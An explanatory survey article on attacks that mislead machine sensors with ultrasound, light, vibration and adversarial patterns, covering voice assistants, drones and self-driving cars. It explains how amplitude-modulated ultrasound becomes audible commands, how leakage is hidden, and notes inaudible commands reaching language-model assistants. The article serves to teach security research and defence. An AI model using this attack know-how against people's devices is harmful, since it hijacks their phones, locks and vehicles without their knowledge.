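# Attacks on machine sensors with sound, light and patterns that people do not notice

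## How a machine turns sound and light into a decision

A sensor attack changes what a machine does by changing what its sensors report. The attacker uses sound, light, or the appearance of an object, without touching the device or breaking into its software. Researchers have tried such attacks on self-driving and driver-assisted cars, drones, and the voice assistants in phones and household speakers.

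In 2017 a group at Zhejiang University in China played spoken commands to phones and other devices as ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear. The phones' microphones still delivered usable voice commands to the software. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that an iPhone placed a FaceTime video call this way and that an Audi's navigation system took instructions. The group tested 16 models of device. Each attack worked on at least one speech recognition system, but not necessarily on every device.

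The field is a little over ten years old. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio interference to put false signals into analogue sensors. The first public experiments on drones and on the cameras and LiDARs of automated cars followed in 2015. (A LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of laser light.) In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) crashed a drone with sound. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) blinded a car camera and gave a LiDAR false echoes in the laboratory. The literature has grown a good deal since. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) identified 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 on road vehicles alone.

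### From a wave to a number

Every sensor in these experiments converts a physical event into a number. An attacker can exploit any step in that conversion.

The first component is the transducer, which turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. In a phone's microphone, it is a thin membrane next to a perforated plate, and together the two store a nearly constant electric charge. A sound wave pushes air through the holes and bends the membrane, which changes the gap between membrane and plate and therefore the voltage. Anything else that pushes on the membrane also bends it. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, calls transducers "naive" because they cannot distinguish a legitimate input from a planted one.

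The voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it. In the ideal textbook case, given in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), an input voltage v(t) comes out as A·v(t), where A is a constant. Real amplifiers have a maximum output, and a signal that would exceed it comes out with its peaks cut off. This is called saturation, the state in which a sensor can no longer register differences. Even below the maximum, the output is not exactly proportional to the input and contains a little of v² as well as v, which nobody notices in normal use.

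The signal then goes through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and removes fast ones. A microphone for speech needs nothing above about 20,000 vibrations a second (20 kHz), roughly the limit of human hearing, so its filter should remove everything higher. But *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017), a study of motion sensors, points out that a filter always weakens some frequencies around its cutoff without removing them.

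Last, an analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. To capture a vibration correctly, it has to take more than two samples per cycle. Audio equipment typically takes 44,100 samples a second, which is enough for frequencies up to about 22 kHz. If a faster signal gets past the filter, the converter samples it too rarely and records it as a slower one, which is called aliasing. For example, if a converter samples 1,000 times a second and the voltage vibrates 1,001 times a second, each sample catches the wave a thousandth of a cycle further along than the one before. The stored numbers then trace a smooth wave of one cycle per second, and they are the same numbers that a real wave of that frequency would produce.

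Manufacturers often pack all of this into a single chip with a digital output, so the analogue parts inside are easy to overlook. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, warn that such chips can still be attacked, and cite successful acoustic attacks on digital motion sensors.

### What the sensors measure

A camera measures how much light of each colour falls on each cell of a grid, and software has to infer distance from that. Cars use cameras for anything that depends on colour or lettering, such as traffic lights and road signs, and for detecting lane markings, pedestrians and other vehicles. Some drones use them to judge their own movement from how the picture shifts. Camera resolution has risen quickly. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, says its sixth-generation system uses a 17-megapixel camera and less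 than half as many cameras per car as before.

Microphones measure rapid changes in air pressure. Voice assistants depend on them entirely, and Waymo's cars carry them on the outside to detect sirens and railway crossings. The company says they can often pick up a siren, and the direction it is moving in, before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

The two main types of motion sensor, accelerometers and gyroscopes, both contain tiny moving parts on a silicon chip. An accelerometer has a small mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. Newton's law gives the force as F = m·a and the spring law gives it as F = −k·d, where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the springs and d the displacement, so the acceleration is a = −k·d/m. The chip measures d and calculates the acceleration from it, so the result is wrong whenever something other than acceleration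 has moved the mass. A gyroscope measures rotation. Its mass vibrates along one line, and when the chip turns, the Coriolis force (which also curves the path of winds on the rotating Earth) pushes the mass sideways by an amount that depends on the rotation. Drones need gyroscopes to stay level. Cars combine both sensors with satellite positioning to estimate where they are, and rely on the motion sensors when the satellite signal drops out. Fitness trackers count steps with an accelerometer.

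A LiDAR sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. Because each pulse travels out and back, the distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, which is about 30 centimetres per billionth of a second. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means the object is 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots marking where the laser hit a surface. Unlike a camera, LiDAR works in the dark and measures distance directly. Cars use it to find obstacles and measure their size and position, but rely largely on cameras to read signs.

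### From a number to an action

Voice assistants act most directly on what their sensors pick up. According to Zhang and colleagues in 2017, the software discards frequencies outside the audible range and passages that are too faint, then waits for a wake word such as "Alexa". It converts the speech that follows into text, usually on a remote server, and carries out the matching command. At the time, Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the voice it had trained on, while the Amazon Echo accepted its wake word from anyone. Once activated, such systems typically took commands in any voice.

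On a drone the path is a loop. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, trace it from the vibrating structure in the motion sensor through the converter and a digital filter to the flight controller, which combines the readings and sets the speed of the motors. The motors move the drone, and the sensor measures the new motion. The usual control rule in open-source flight software looks at the error e, the difference between the orientation the drone should have and the one its sensors report, and calculates

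correction = G_P · e + G_I · (accumulated past e) + G_D · (rate of change of e).

The first term responds to the present error. The second removes small errors that persist, and the third damps the response so that the drone does not overshoot. The three G's are constants that the owner can tune. None of these terms checks whether the reading is plausible. If the gyroscope reports a violent roll that is not happening, the controller's correction makes the drone actually roll.

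Cars take the most steps to get from sensor to decision. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, a sequence of separate programs. Image processing turns the camera's raw output into a usable picture. A detector, usually a neural network, then finds objects in the picture and gives each one a box, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. LiDAR has its own detectors, which draw boxes around clusters of points. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that pedestrian boxes in successive frames become one person walking at a certain speed. Other programs forecast where everyone will be over the next several seconds and plan a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

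Most robotaxi designs also perform sensor fusion, combining the readings of several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which merges finished detections. A late-fusion system might treat a bounding box from the camera and one from the LiDAR as the same object if they overlap by more than some threshold.

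Khan and colleagues also point out that engineers build each stage on the assumption that the stage before it is correct, so an early error can reach the brakes. But the tracker may filter out a phantom that lasts for only one frame. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, also notes that the scores engineers use to judge a detector may be only weakly related to what the planner needs. For both reasons, an attack that has been shown only to lower a detector's scores would not necessarily cause a crash.

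The classical sequence is also becoming less common. In 2024 Tesla replaced it in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. In June 2025 the company began a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, using only cameras. Waymo still combines cameras, LiDAR and radar. The industry calls the newer design "end-to-end", but in security research an end-to-end test is one that measures what the whole vehicle does, not only what one component reports. Many end-to-end designs keep recognisable stages for perception and planning and train them jointly, rather than using one undivided network. Still, a successful attack on a stand-alone detector is weaker evidence about a car that does not have one.

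### What the attacker wants and knows

Attackers who want to affect a machine's decisions have two aims. Spoofing means making a sensor report something plausible but false, such as a command that nobody in the room spoke. Denial of service means making the readings useless, for example by dazzling a camera until the picture is white. Spoofing usually takes more skill, but denial of service can be just as harmful. A drone may fall out of the sky if its gyroscope is full of noise. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists collision, drift and loss of navigation among the results of wrong position estimates, whatever the attacker intended. Petit and colleagues counted forcing a car to stop on the hard shoulder as a successful attack. In *SoK*, another systematisation, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add eavesdropping through signals that leak from sensors,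 but this steals information and does not change the machine's decisions.

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker had to know. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target's inner workings, and a black-box attack does not. Researchers apply these terms to two different things. Khan and colleagues mean knowledge of the neural network's structure and internal parameters, and they call partial knowledge "grey-box". Xiao and colleagues mean knowledge of the sensor, such as the model of the chip and the frequencies to which it is sensitive. By the second definition, dazzling a camera with a laser is black-box, because every camera saturates if the light is strong enough. Shaking an accelerometer with sound is white-box, because the attacker has to find the chip's resonance, the natural frequency at which its structure vibrates most strongly.

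The term "black-box" can also suggest that a device is better protected than it is. Zhang and colleagues and Trippel and colleagues both assumed an attacker who never touches the victim's device but studies another of the same model beforehand. This is easy with a mass-produced phone but harder with a robotaxi, which the operator does not sell. Khan and colleagues found that most of the black-box studies in their collection dealt with attacks on cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar tended to assume that the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

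### Why ordinary computer security does not help

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data as it travels between devices, and a digital signature proves that a message came from a particular device and that nobody has altered it since. These tools are enough to stop some attacks on sensors. For example, researchers have sent false tyre-pressure readings to cars by radio, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave such cases out of their survey because cryptography can easily protect the link.

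But a signature protects a number only once the number exists. If sound has already shaken the accelerometer, a secure processor will put a valid signature on the false reading. A valid software update or a proof that the program has no bugs would not help either, because the program is correctly handling the number it received. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace the problem to the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one, a step that nobody can authenticate. They credit Fu and Xu with the name "transduction attack" for an attack that exploits a sensor's physics in this way, though they prefer a broader term themselves.

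Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a Fitbit, a fitness tracker, record 3,000 steps an hour that nobody had taken. The stakes were low, but the tracker's software could not detect that the steps were false, and its designers had not programmed it to check.

This is partly because designers rarely learn of the weakness. Xiao and colleagues observe that manufacturers test sensors mainly for accuracy, using the kind of signal each sensor is meant to measure, and that data sheets do not document how sensors respond to other kinds. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference go further, but cover only certain frequency ranges. An engineer who follows the data sheet exactly can therefore still build a vulnerable product.

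Better filters and shielding can close some of these gaps, and software can compare one sensor with another that works on a different physical principle. Filters and shielding do not help against a picture of a pedestrian on a billboard, because the camera and its electronics measure the light correctly and the mistake first appears in the object detector.

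## What it means for a signal to escape human notice

"Invisible" here describes any signal that can mislead a machine without alarming the people nearby, which can happen in four ways. The signal may lie outside the range of the human senses, like ultrasound or infrared light. It may change too fast for people to register, like the flicker of some lamps. People may perceive it but not notice it, like a few small marks on a road. Or they may notice it and understand it correctly without realizing how a machine could respond, like a passer-by who knows that the pedestrian on a billboard is only a picture but not that a car might brake for it.

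### The limits of human hearing and sight

The usual figure for the upper limit of hearing is 20 kHz, but hearing has no sharp cutoff, and higher sounds have to be louder to be heard. Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022), in *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, played pure tones into the right ear of young adults, who adjusted the volume until they could barely hear each one. The median threshold was 39.3 decibels at 14.6 kHz and 115.5 decibels at 26.4 kHz, which is more than 6,000 times the sound pressure. Of 21 volunteers, six could not reliably hear anything above 20 kHz at the highest level the researchers allowed. The other 15 could all hear tones up to at least 21.5 kHz.

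Those figures are for sound that travels through air. When a vibrating device presses against the skull, people can hear ultrasound up to at least 120 kHz, according to the review *Perception Mechanism of Bone-Conducted Ultrasound and Its Clinical Use*. This requires contact with the body, so it does not help a bystander detect an attack from across a room.

*Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* (Emmerich, Gil and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual visible range of light as wavelengths of 400 to 780 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The eye's sensitivity falls steeply beyond the red end, and at 850 nanometres, in the near infrared, it is about a million times lower than at its peak. People have still seen pulsed infrared lasers at wavelengths of up to 1,200 nanometres. If the pulses are intense enough, pigment in the eye absorbs two particles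 of light at once, and the beam appears as a colour of roughly half its real wavelength. The study's five volunteers sat in the dark for 20 minutes before looking at a small laser square projected onto the retina, so the results are weak evidence of what a pedestrian would see in daylight.

People also have a limit for seeing flicker, called the critical flicker fusion threshold, above which a flashing light looks steady. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, measured it in 88 people aged 18 to 35. The average threshold was about 50 flashes a second (50 Hz), but one person's was 34 and another's was 61.

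These figures apply to a small, plain light. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, showed ten viewers a uniform patch, and the flicker disappeared near 65 Hz as expected. When they used a patch with one bright half and one dark half and swapped the halves, the median viewer still saw disturbances at about 500 Hz, and several viewers reported them above 800 Hz. Davis and colleagues think rapid eye movements cause this by sweeping the sharp edge across the retina while the light is changing. Blurring the edge made the two viewers they retested less sensitive. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* also reports a large effect of shape. Small solid squares stopped flickering just under 50 Hz, but people could detect flicker in outlined letters at up to 250 Hz. On the road, *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual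 Stress* notes that eye movements can turn fast flicker into a visible row of ghost images, particularly at night. An attacker who relies on the textbook limit could therefore produce flicker that people notice.

Marks that people can see but do not notice have no comparable threshold, because noticing depends on where people look and what they expect. The closest evidence comes from *IAP* (2025), which describes a way of making patches that blend into a digital image and still fool a neural network. Its 28 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, compared clean images with patched ones on screen. They picked out patches made by an older method 94.5% of the time, but the blended patches only 4.2% of the time. A driver who is not looking for patches might miss even more of them. But the blended patches existed only in digital images, and printing one and sticking it to a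 real object could make it easier to see.

### What the sensor was designed to measure

Xiao and colleagues classify signals by what the sensor was designed to measure rather than by what people can perceive. They call a signal in-band if it is of the kind and range that the sensor was built for, and out-of-band if it is not but still changes the reading. They divide out-of-band signals into two types.

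An out-of-range signal is the kind of energy a sensor is designed to measure, but at the wrong strength or frequency. For example, ultrasound is too high in pitch for a microphone, and a laser that saturates a camera is too strong. Signals at the wrong frequency get through because of the faults in amplifiers, filters and converters described earlier, including aliasing.

A cross-field signal is a different kind of energy from the one the sensor is meant to measure. A gyroscope should respond to rotation, but sound at its resonant frequency also moves the tiny structure inside. This adds an unwanted oscillation, which Xiao and colleagues write as A·cos(ωt + φ), where A is its strength, ω the frequency of the sound, t the time and φ the starting point of the wave. The effect can also take more steps, as when laser light on a microphone produces heat, the heat produces movement, and the movement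 produces a voltage.

A stray signal is a threat only if the sensor converts it efficiently. Xiao and colleagues observe that ordinary radio interference rarely works against the microscopic mechanical parts in motion sensors. They suppose that the parts are too small, and that only waves a few thousandths of a millimetre long would interact with them well.

Their survey leaves out false LiDAR echoes, because laser pulses are exactly what a LiDAR is supposed to detect. It also leaves out physical objects with adversarial patterns (patterns computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer), since these do not exploit a weakness in the sensor. Both are in-band. Crossing the two classifications gives twelve combinations:

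| How it escapes people | In-band | Out-of-range | Cross-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the senses | Infrared pulses that imitate a LiDAR echo | Ultrasound that a microphone turns into a voice command | Ultrasound that shakes a gyroscope |
| Too fast to register | A picture alternating with its negative in front of a high-speed camera | Lamp flicker that leaves stripes in an ordinary camera's image | A laser whose rapid changes in brightness carry speech to a microphone |
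| Perceived but not noticed | Small marks that lane-keeping software takes for a line | Ultrasound with a faint audible hiss | A tone hidden in music that shakes an accelerometer |
| Noticed and understood | A picture of a pedestrian on a billboard | A bright lamp that blinds a camera | A loud noise that disturbs a drone's gyroscope |

People miss the silent voice command and the false laser echo for the same reason, but a better filter could stop only the voice command. When a picture and its negative alternate fast enough, people see plain grey. Flicker that people cannot see is nearly always too fast for an ordinary camera as well, which is why the table includes a high-speed camera. A camera taking 30 pictures a second can correctly record changes only up to 15 Hz, well below the fastest flicker people can see.

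### Digital tampering, camouflage and sun glare

All twelve examples depend on a signal that leads a machine to a false reading or conclusion that a person in the same place would not reach. Several familiar problems look similar but differ in who causes them or whom they deceive.

A digital adversarial example is an image file whose pixels someone has altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, write the task of making one as a search for an altered image X′ that minimises

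−log P(target | X′), with the largest change to any pixel value equal to ε.

Here P is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants, and ε limits how far the image may depart from the original. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. In a well-known example, a tiny change makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this change is less than one step on that scale, so a standard image file could not store it. An attacker on the street has no access to the file. A physical pattern has to work despite printing, changing light, distance and camera noise, so an attack that works on a file is only weak evidence of a danger on the road.

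Ordinary camouflage, such as a hunter's jacket, is meant to hide the wearer from people or animals. If a camera misses the wearer too, there is no gap between human and machine perception. But a brightly patterned shirt would count as a sensor attack if it stopped a car from detecting a pedestrian whom everyone on the pavement could see clearly.

Sun glare can saturate a camera just as a lamp can, and nothing in the image distinguishes them. An engineer can estimate how often a car will drive into a low sun and decide whether that is acceptable, but an attacker can wait to aim a lamp until the car reaches the junction where the camera matters most. Some precautions work against both, so a car that handles glare well is also better defended against attack.

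### Cases near the edge

People can see a dazzling light. If someone aims a narrow beam at a camera, a bystander may see only a bright spot, but will know that it is a light. A floodlight that also blinds the driver is harder to classify. The driver can no longer see the road, but knows this and can slow down. If the car's software treats the white picture as an empty road, the driver is aware of a failure that the software has not detected. If the software detects that the camera has failed and slows the car, the attack is ordinary dazzling that happens to affect a machine.

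Near-ultrasound, around the upper limit of hearing, can be silent to one person and annoying to another. In *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, Yamada, Kuwano and colleagues (2024) played recordings of a dental drill to 62 people in Japan. One recording contained only the parts of the sound above 15 kHz. It was audible to 20 of the 25 teenagers, 16 of the 23 adults under 40, and none of the 14 people over 40. Greater loudness can reduce this difference. Weichenberger and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers put rodent repellents outside a restaurant. The sound was strongest around 20 kHz, at levels of 90 to 130 decibels. All 35 participants, aged 20 to 50, heard it, and about half found it uncomfortable. A claim that an attack is inaudible therefore means little unless it states the loudness at the listener's ear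 and the age of the listeners.

Ultrasound can also produce sound at lower, audible frequencies, because loudspeakers and the air itself cause distortion similar to the kind that lets a microphone turn ultrasound into speech. Xiao and colleagues warn that an attacker who raises the power to reach further may cause audible leakage, though they do not report how loud it is. The attack then moves from "outside the senses" to "perceived but not noticed", or fails because someone notices a voice with no apparent source.

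The same sticker on a road sign can fall into either of two groups, depending on how the driver responds. A driver whose eyes pass over it has perceived it without noticing. A driver who looks at it, takes it for graffiti and still reads the sign correctly has understood it. Neither driver is misled. If the sticker covers so much of the sign that people misread it too, it is ordinary vandalism, and we don't need a theory of machine perception to explain it.

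### Whether people are really unaffected

This approach assumes that a signal that misleads the machine does not affect people's judgement. Researchers have tested that assumption most thoroughly with altered images.

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that an ensemble of ten neural networks would confuse pairs such as cats and dogs or spiders and snakes. The networks had an added layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. The researchers showed the photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed each one with a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and asked which of two things the photograph showed. The alterations (ε = 32) were visible, but small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still identify the subject correctly.

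Any smudge on a photograph might cause mistakes, so the experiment also used unaltered photographs and photographs with the alteration flipped upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on those with the flipped alteration. In some trials neither choice was right, such as when people had to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In these trials, people chose the attack's target label more than half the time in all three groups of images. The effect appeared in quick answers, but was not statistically significant in slow ones.

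*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who viewed the images briefly made roughly 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on the altered images than on the flipped controls. This is probably not an independent replication, because many of the same researchers wrote both papers and the number of participants is identical in every group (35, 24 and 32).

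The new experiments removed the time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, altered towards different labels, and chose which looked more like a given thing. In one test, they chose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Since the omelette itself doesn't help answer that question, people had to rely on whatever the alteration contributed. Three such experiments, with about 390 people each, used much smaller changes, from ε = 2 to ε = 16. People's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

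In the experiment with two competing false labels, people followed the smallest alteration on 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not been used to make the images followed it on 85.3%. People also made few mistakes when asked what a single altered image showed. The alterations do influence people, but they only slightly bias a forced choice, so there is no reason to fear that they will make drivers mistake a stop sign for something else.

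Others dispute how much people and networks have in common here. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to a strange image, even one that looks like television static. But predicting a machine's label is different from being fooled by the image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses, which people based on superficial features such as colour and made from a short list of answers. When its experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

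A different kind of network produced a larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) changed photographs using networks that had been trained on altered images to make the networks harder to fool. They kept each change small enough that random changes of the same total size do not affect people's answers. Viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the change aimed at a particular animal, viewers chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

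Such an attack would no longer escape human notice in any of the four senses, because people would reach the same false conclusion as the machine. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a similar problem in tests of image-recognition software. Common attack methods sometimes change an image so much that people no longer agree with its official label, yet the test still counts the machine's answer as an error, so a high success rate on such images overstates the gap between human and machine judgments.

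Training networks to resist small changes also leaves a gap between how they and people classify images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of other participants predicted people's choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, while each of the four networks used to make the images matched them 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. The networks' average had to be about half, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matched each choice. For a fairer comparison, the study also tested 17 other networks that were trained to resist small changes but played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

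The evidence is thinner for sound and flicker. Weichenberger and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people doing a memory task while a 21.5 kHz tone played. Two frontal areas were more active when the tone was too quiet to hear than when it was audible, but neither condition differed significantly from silence. They also describe an earlier study in which 15 minutes of an inaudible 20 kHz tone caused no symptoms, while people who wrongly believed that ultrasound was present reported slightly more ear pain and dizziness. *Illusory motion and vection induced by a printed static image* reports that a printed optical illusion seemed to move more under lamps flickering at up to 100 Hz, which is too fast for most people to see as flicker.

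## Ultrasound that microphones hear as speech

In a phone, the low-pass filter behind the microphone is supposed to remove everything above about 20 kHz. An attacker can still send a voice command as ultrasound because the components in front of the filter slightly distort loud ultrasound. The attacker shapes the sound so that this distortion reproduces a human voice at audible frequencies, which the filter is designed to let through.

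### How distortion recovers a voice

Besides the input itself, a real microphone's output contains a little of the input squared:

S_out = k1·S_in + k2·S_in²

S_in is the sound wave and S_out the voltage. The constant k1 is the ordinary amplification, and k2 is much smaller. The k1 term leaves every frequency where it was. The squared term multiplies the wave by itself, and multiplying two waves produces two new ones, at the difference and the sum of their frequencies:

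cos(a)·cos(b) = ½·cos(a − b) + ½·cos(a + b)

Suppose an attacker wants the microphone to record a 1 kHz tone, about two octaves above middle C. The attacker plays a steady 30 kHz tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall 1,000 times a second. This is amplitude modulation, which AM radio also uses. The result is mathematically the same as three steady tones at 29, 30 and 31 kHz, all too high to hear.

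Inside the microphone, the squared term combines these tones in pairs. The differences 30 − 29 and 31 − 30 both give 1 kHz, and 31 − 29 gives 2 kHz. The sums all fall between 58 and 62 kHz. The filter removes the sums and the three original tones, leaving only 1 and 2 kHz. If the carrier's strength drops to zero in each cycle, the unwanted 2 kHz tone has a quarter of the amplitude of the 1 kHz tone.

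Speech works the same way. If v(t) is the voice signal and f the carrier frequency, the attacker plays (1 + v(t))·cos(2πft), and after the filter the squared term has become

(k2/2)·(1 + 2v(t) + v(t)²)

The 1 is a constant and makes no sound. The term 2v(t) is the command, and v(t)² is a distortion that corresponds to the 2 kHz tone in the example. The distortion is usually too weak to stop an assistant from recognising the words, but several defences check for it.

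The voice comes from a squared term, so doubling the ultrasound's pressure makes the voice four times as strong, while quiet ultrasound has almost no effect. These attacks therefore need a lot of power. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 decibels 10 centimetres from their speaker.

### DolphinAttack's results

The 2017 DolphinAttack experiments covered seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every word correctly. The maximum distance was 175 centimetres for an iPhone 4s and 165 for an Amazon Echo, but only 4 for an iPhone 6s. Both iPhones ran Siri, so the researchers attributed most of the difference to the microphones and circuits. On the iPhone 6 Plus, they could activate Siri from 2 centimetres but never got it to recognise a full command.

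In tests at 20 centimetres, averaged over five languages, an Apple Watch recognised "Hey Siri" every time, a command to switch on airplane mode 98% of the time, and a command to call a ten-digit number 96% of the time. Noise made longer commands much less reliable. With street sounds playing at 75 to 85 decibels, "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time, but the airplane mode command worked only 30% of the time.

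The car test used a speaker 10 centimetres from the microphone of an Audi Q3 and covered only commands given after someone had switched on voice control by hand. It showed that the car's microphone has the same weakness as a phone's, but not that someone at the roadside could send a passing car to the wrong address.

Most of these results came from laboratory equipment. A smartphone version worked at 2 centimetres, or 27 centimetres with a small amplifier. A separate paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reports successful attacks on an Android phone from more than three metres away and on an Echo from more than two.

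### Range and audible leakage

More power extends the range, but above a certain level the loudspeaker's own distortion turns the ultrasound into speech, and people nearby hear the command. In another paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) write that the three-metre attack got its range by becoming partly audible.

The solution from Roy and colleagues was to divide the signal among many speakers. The voice reappears only when the carrier mixes with the part of the signal that holds the speech. If different speakers play the two parts, neither can reproduce the command, and the mixing happens in the victim's microphone. A garbled sound still leaks out because of the v(t)² term. Roy and colleagues therefore also split the speech into narrow frequency bands and spread these over the speakers, which moved the leakage below about 50 Hz, where human hearing is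 poor.

With 61 small speakers, the wake word worked half the time at an average distance of 7.3 metres, with a maximum of 9.1 metres for a Samsung phone. Splitting the signal into bands reduced the leakage from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to between 5 and 10 decibels below it. The attack worked across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. This suggests that closing them would stop the attacker the group had imagined, who controls devices in nearby homes from a parked car.

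*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later, long-range version of DolphinAttack reached 19.8 metres against an iPhone X and 10 metres against an iPhone SE. Its 40 speakers, external power supply and signal generator would be hard to hide in a café. Portable attacks had reached only about three metres, which Ning and colleagues consider too close. They cite research suggesting that people rarely become suspicious of strangers farther away than that.

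The MetaAttack device fits in a travel bag. It filters out the audible leakage after the sound leaves the speakers, rather than dividing the signal. The filter is an acoustic metamaterial, a structure that controls sound through its shape, with features smaller than the sound's wavelength. It also concentrates the ultrasound, so a few speakers can replace many. Across five assistants, single commands succeeded 76% of the time on average at 8.85 metres.

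MetaAttack sends each command five times, but the attempts are probably not independent. If a phone does not respond to the first command because it is lying at a bad angle or has an insensitive microphone, it will probably not respond to the other four either. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore probably lower than the 99.9% (1 − 0.24⁵) expected from five independent attempts with a 76% chance each.

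### Attacks through a tabletop

Ultrasound fades quickly in air and is easy to block, but it travels well through many solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid a small vibrating disc under a table and sent commands through the tabletop to phones lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phone models, and almost equally well whether a phone lay face up or face down. It worked well through metal, glass and fibreboard, three of the four types of table they tested. On a metal table it reached 9.1 metres, the length of the longest table they could get.

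The group also dealt with the problem that assistants answer out loud, which earlier work had mostly left aside. Their attack first told the phone to turn its volume down. In an office with about 40 decibels of background noise, the answers then faded into the noise within 50 to 100 centimetres, but a microphone hidden under the table could still pick them up. This let the attacker hold a conversation with the assistant. In one demonstration the phone read out a text message containing a login code, and in another it called a contact, whom the attacker deceived with a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. The attack requires someone to place equipment under the victim's table beforehand.

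A tablecloth can be a very cheap defence, and SciTechDaily quotes one of the developers, Ning Zhang, recommending one. Soft woven fabric transmits vibrations poorly, so less of the ultrasound reaches the phone.

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2020 work neglected a source of distortion. High frequencies travel faster than low ones in a solid plate, so the parts of a command separate as it crosses the table. In the approximation they use, the speed grows with the square root of the frequency. Their attack estimates the distance to the phone and adjusts the command in advance to compensate. In tests on six smartphones, the median activation rates were above 89.8%.

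### Attacks from ordinary loudspeakers

All the attacks described so far need special equipment near the victim. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) used the victim's own speakers instead. The attacker hides the command in a video, a website or an app, and the victim's computer or phone plays it. Ordinary speakers produce nothing above about 22 kHz, so the signal has to fit between 16 and 22 kHz.

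Commands played from a second device's speaker worked on 16 of the 17 devices the group tested, and the iPhone 6 Plus was again the exception. Ten devices could be attacked through their own speaker. This is harder because assistants mute or lower the speaker as soon as they recognise the wake word, which left as little as 0.77 seconds for the command. The attacker could also silence the assistant's reply on only three models, all iPhones. In one demonstration, a web page open on a desktop computer made a nearby Android phone unlock a smart lock. The researchers owned all the devices.

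NUIT is less certain to be inaudible, because it uses frequencies as low as 16 kHz, which many young people can hear. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. Xia and colleagues reply that they keep the signal below the threshold of hearing at each frequency. But that threshold differs a great deal from person to person, so a teenager in the room might hear a signal that falls below a standard hearing curve.

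Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, showed that inaudible speech can also reach assistants built on large language models.

### Speech carried by laser light

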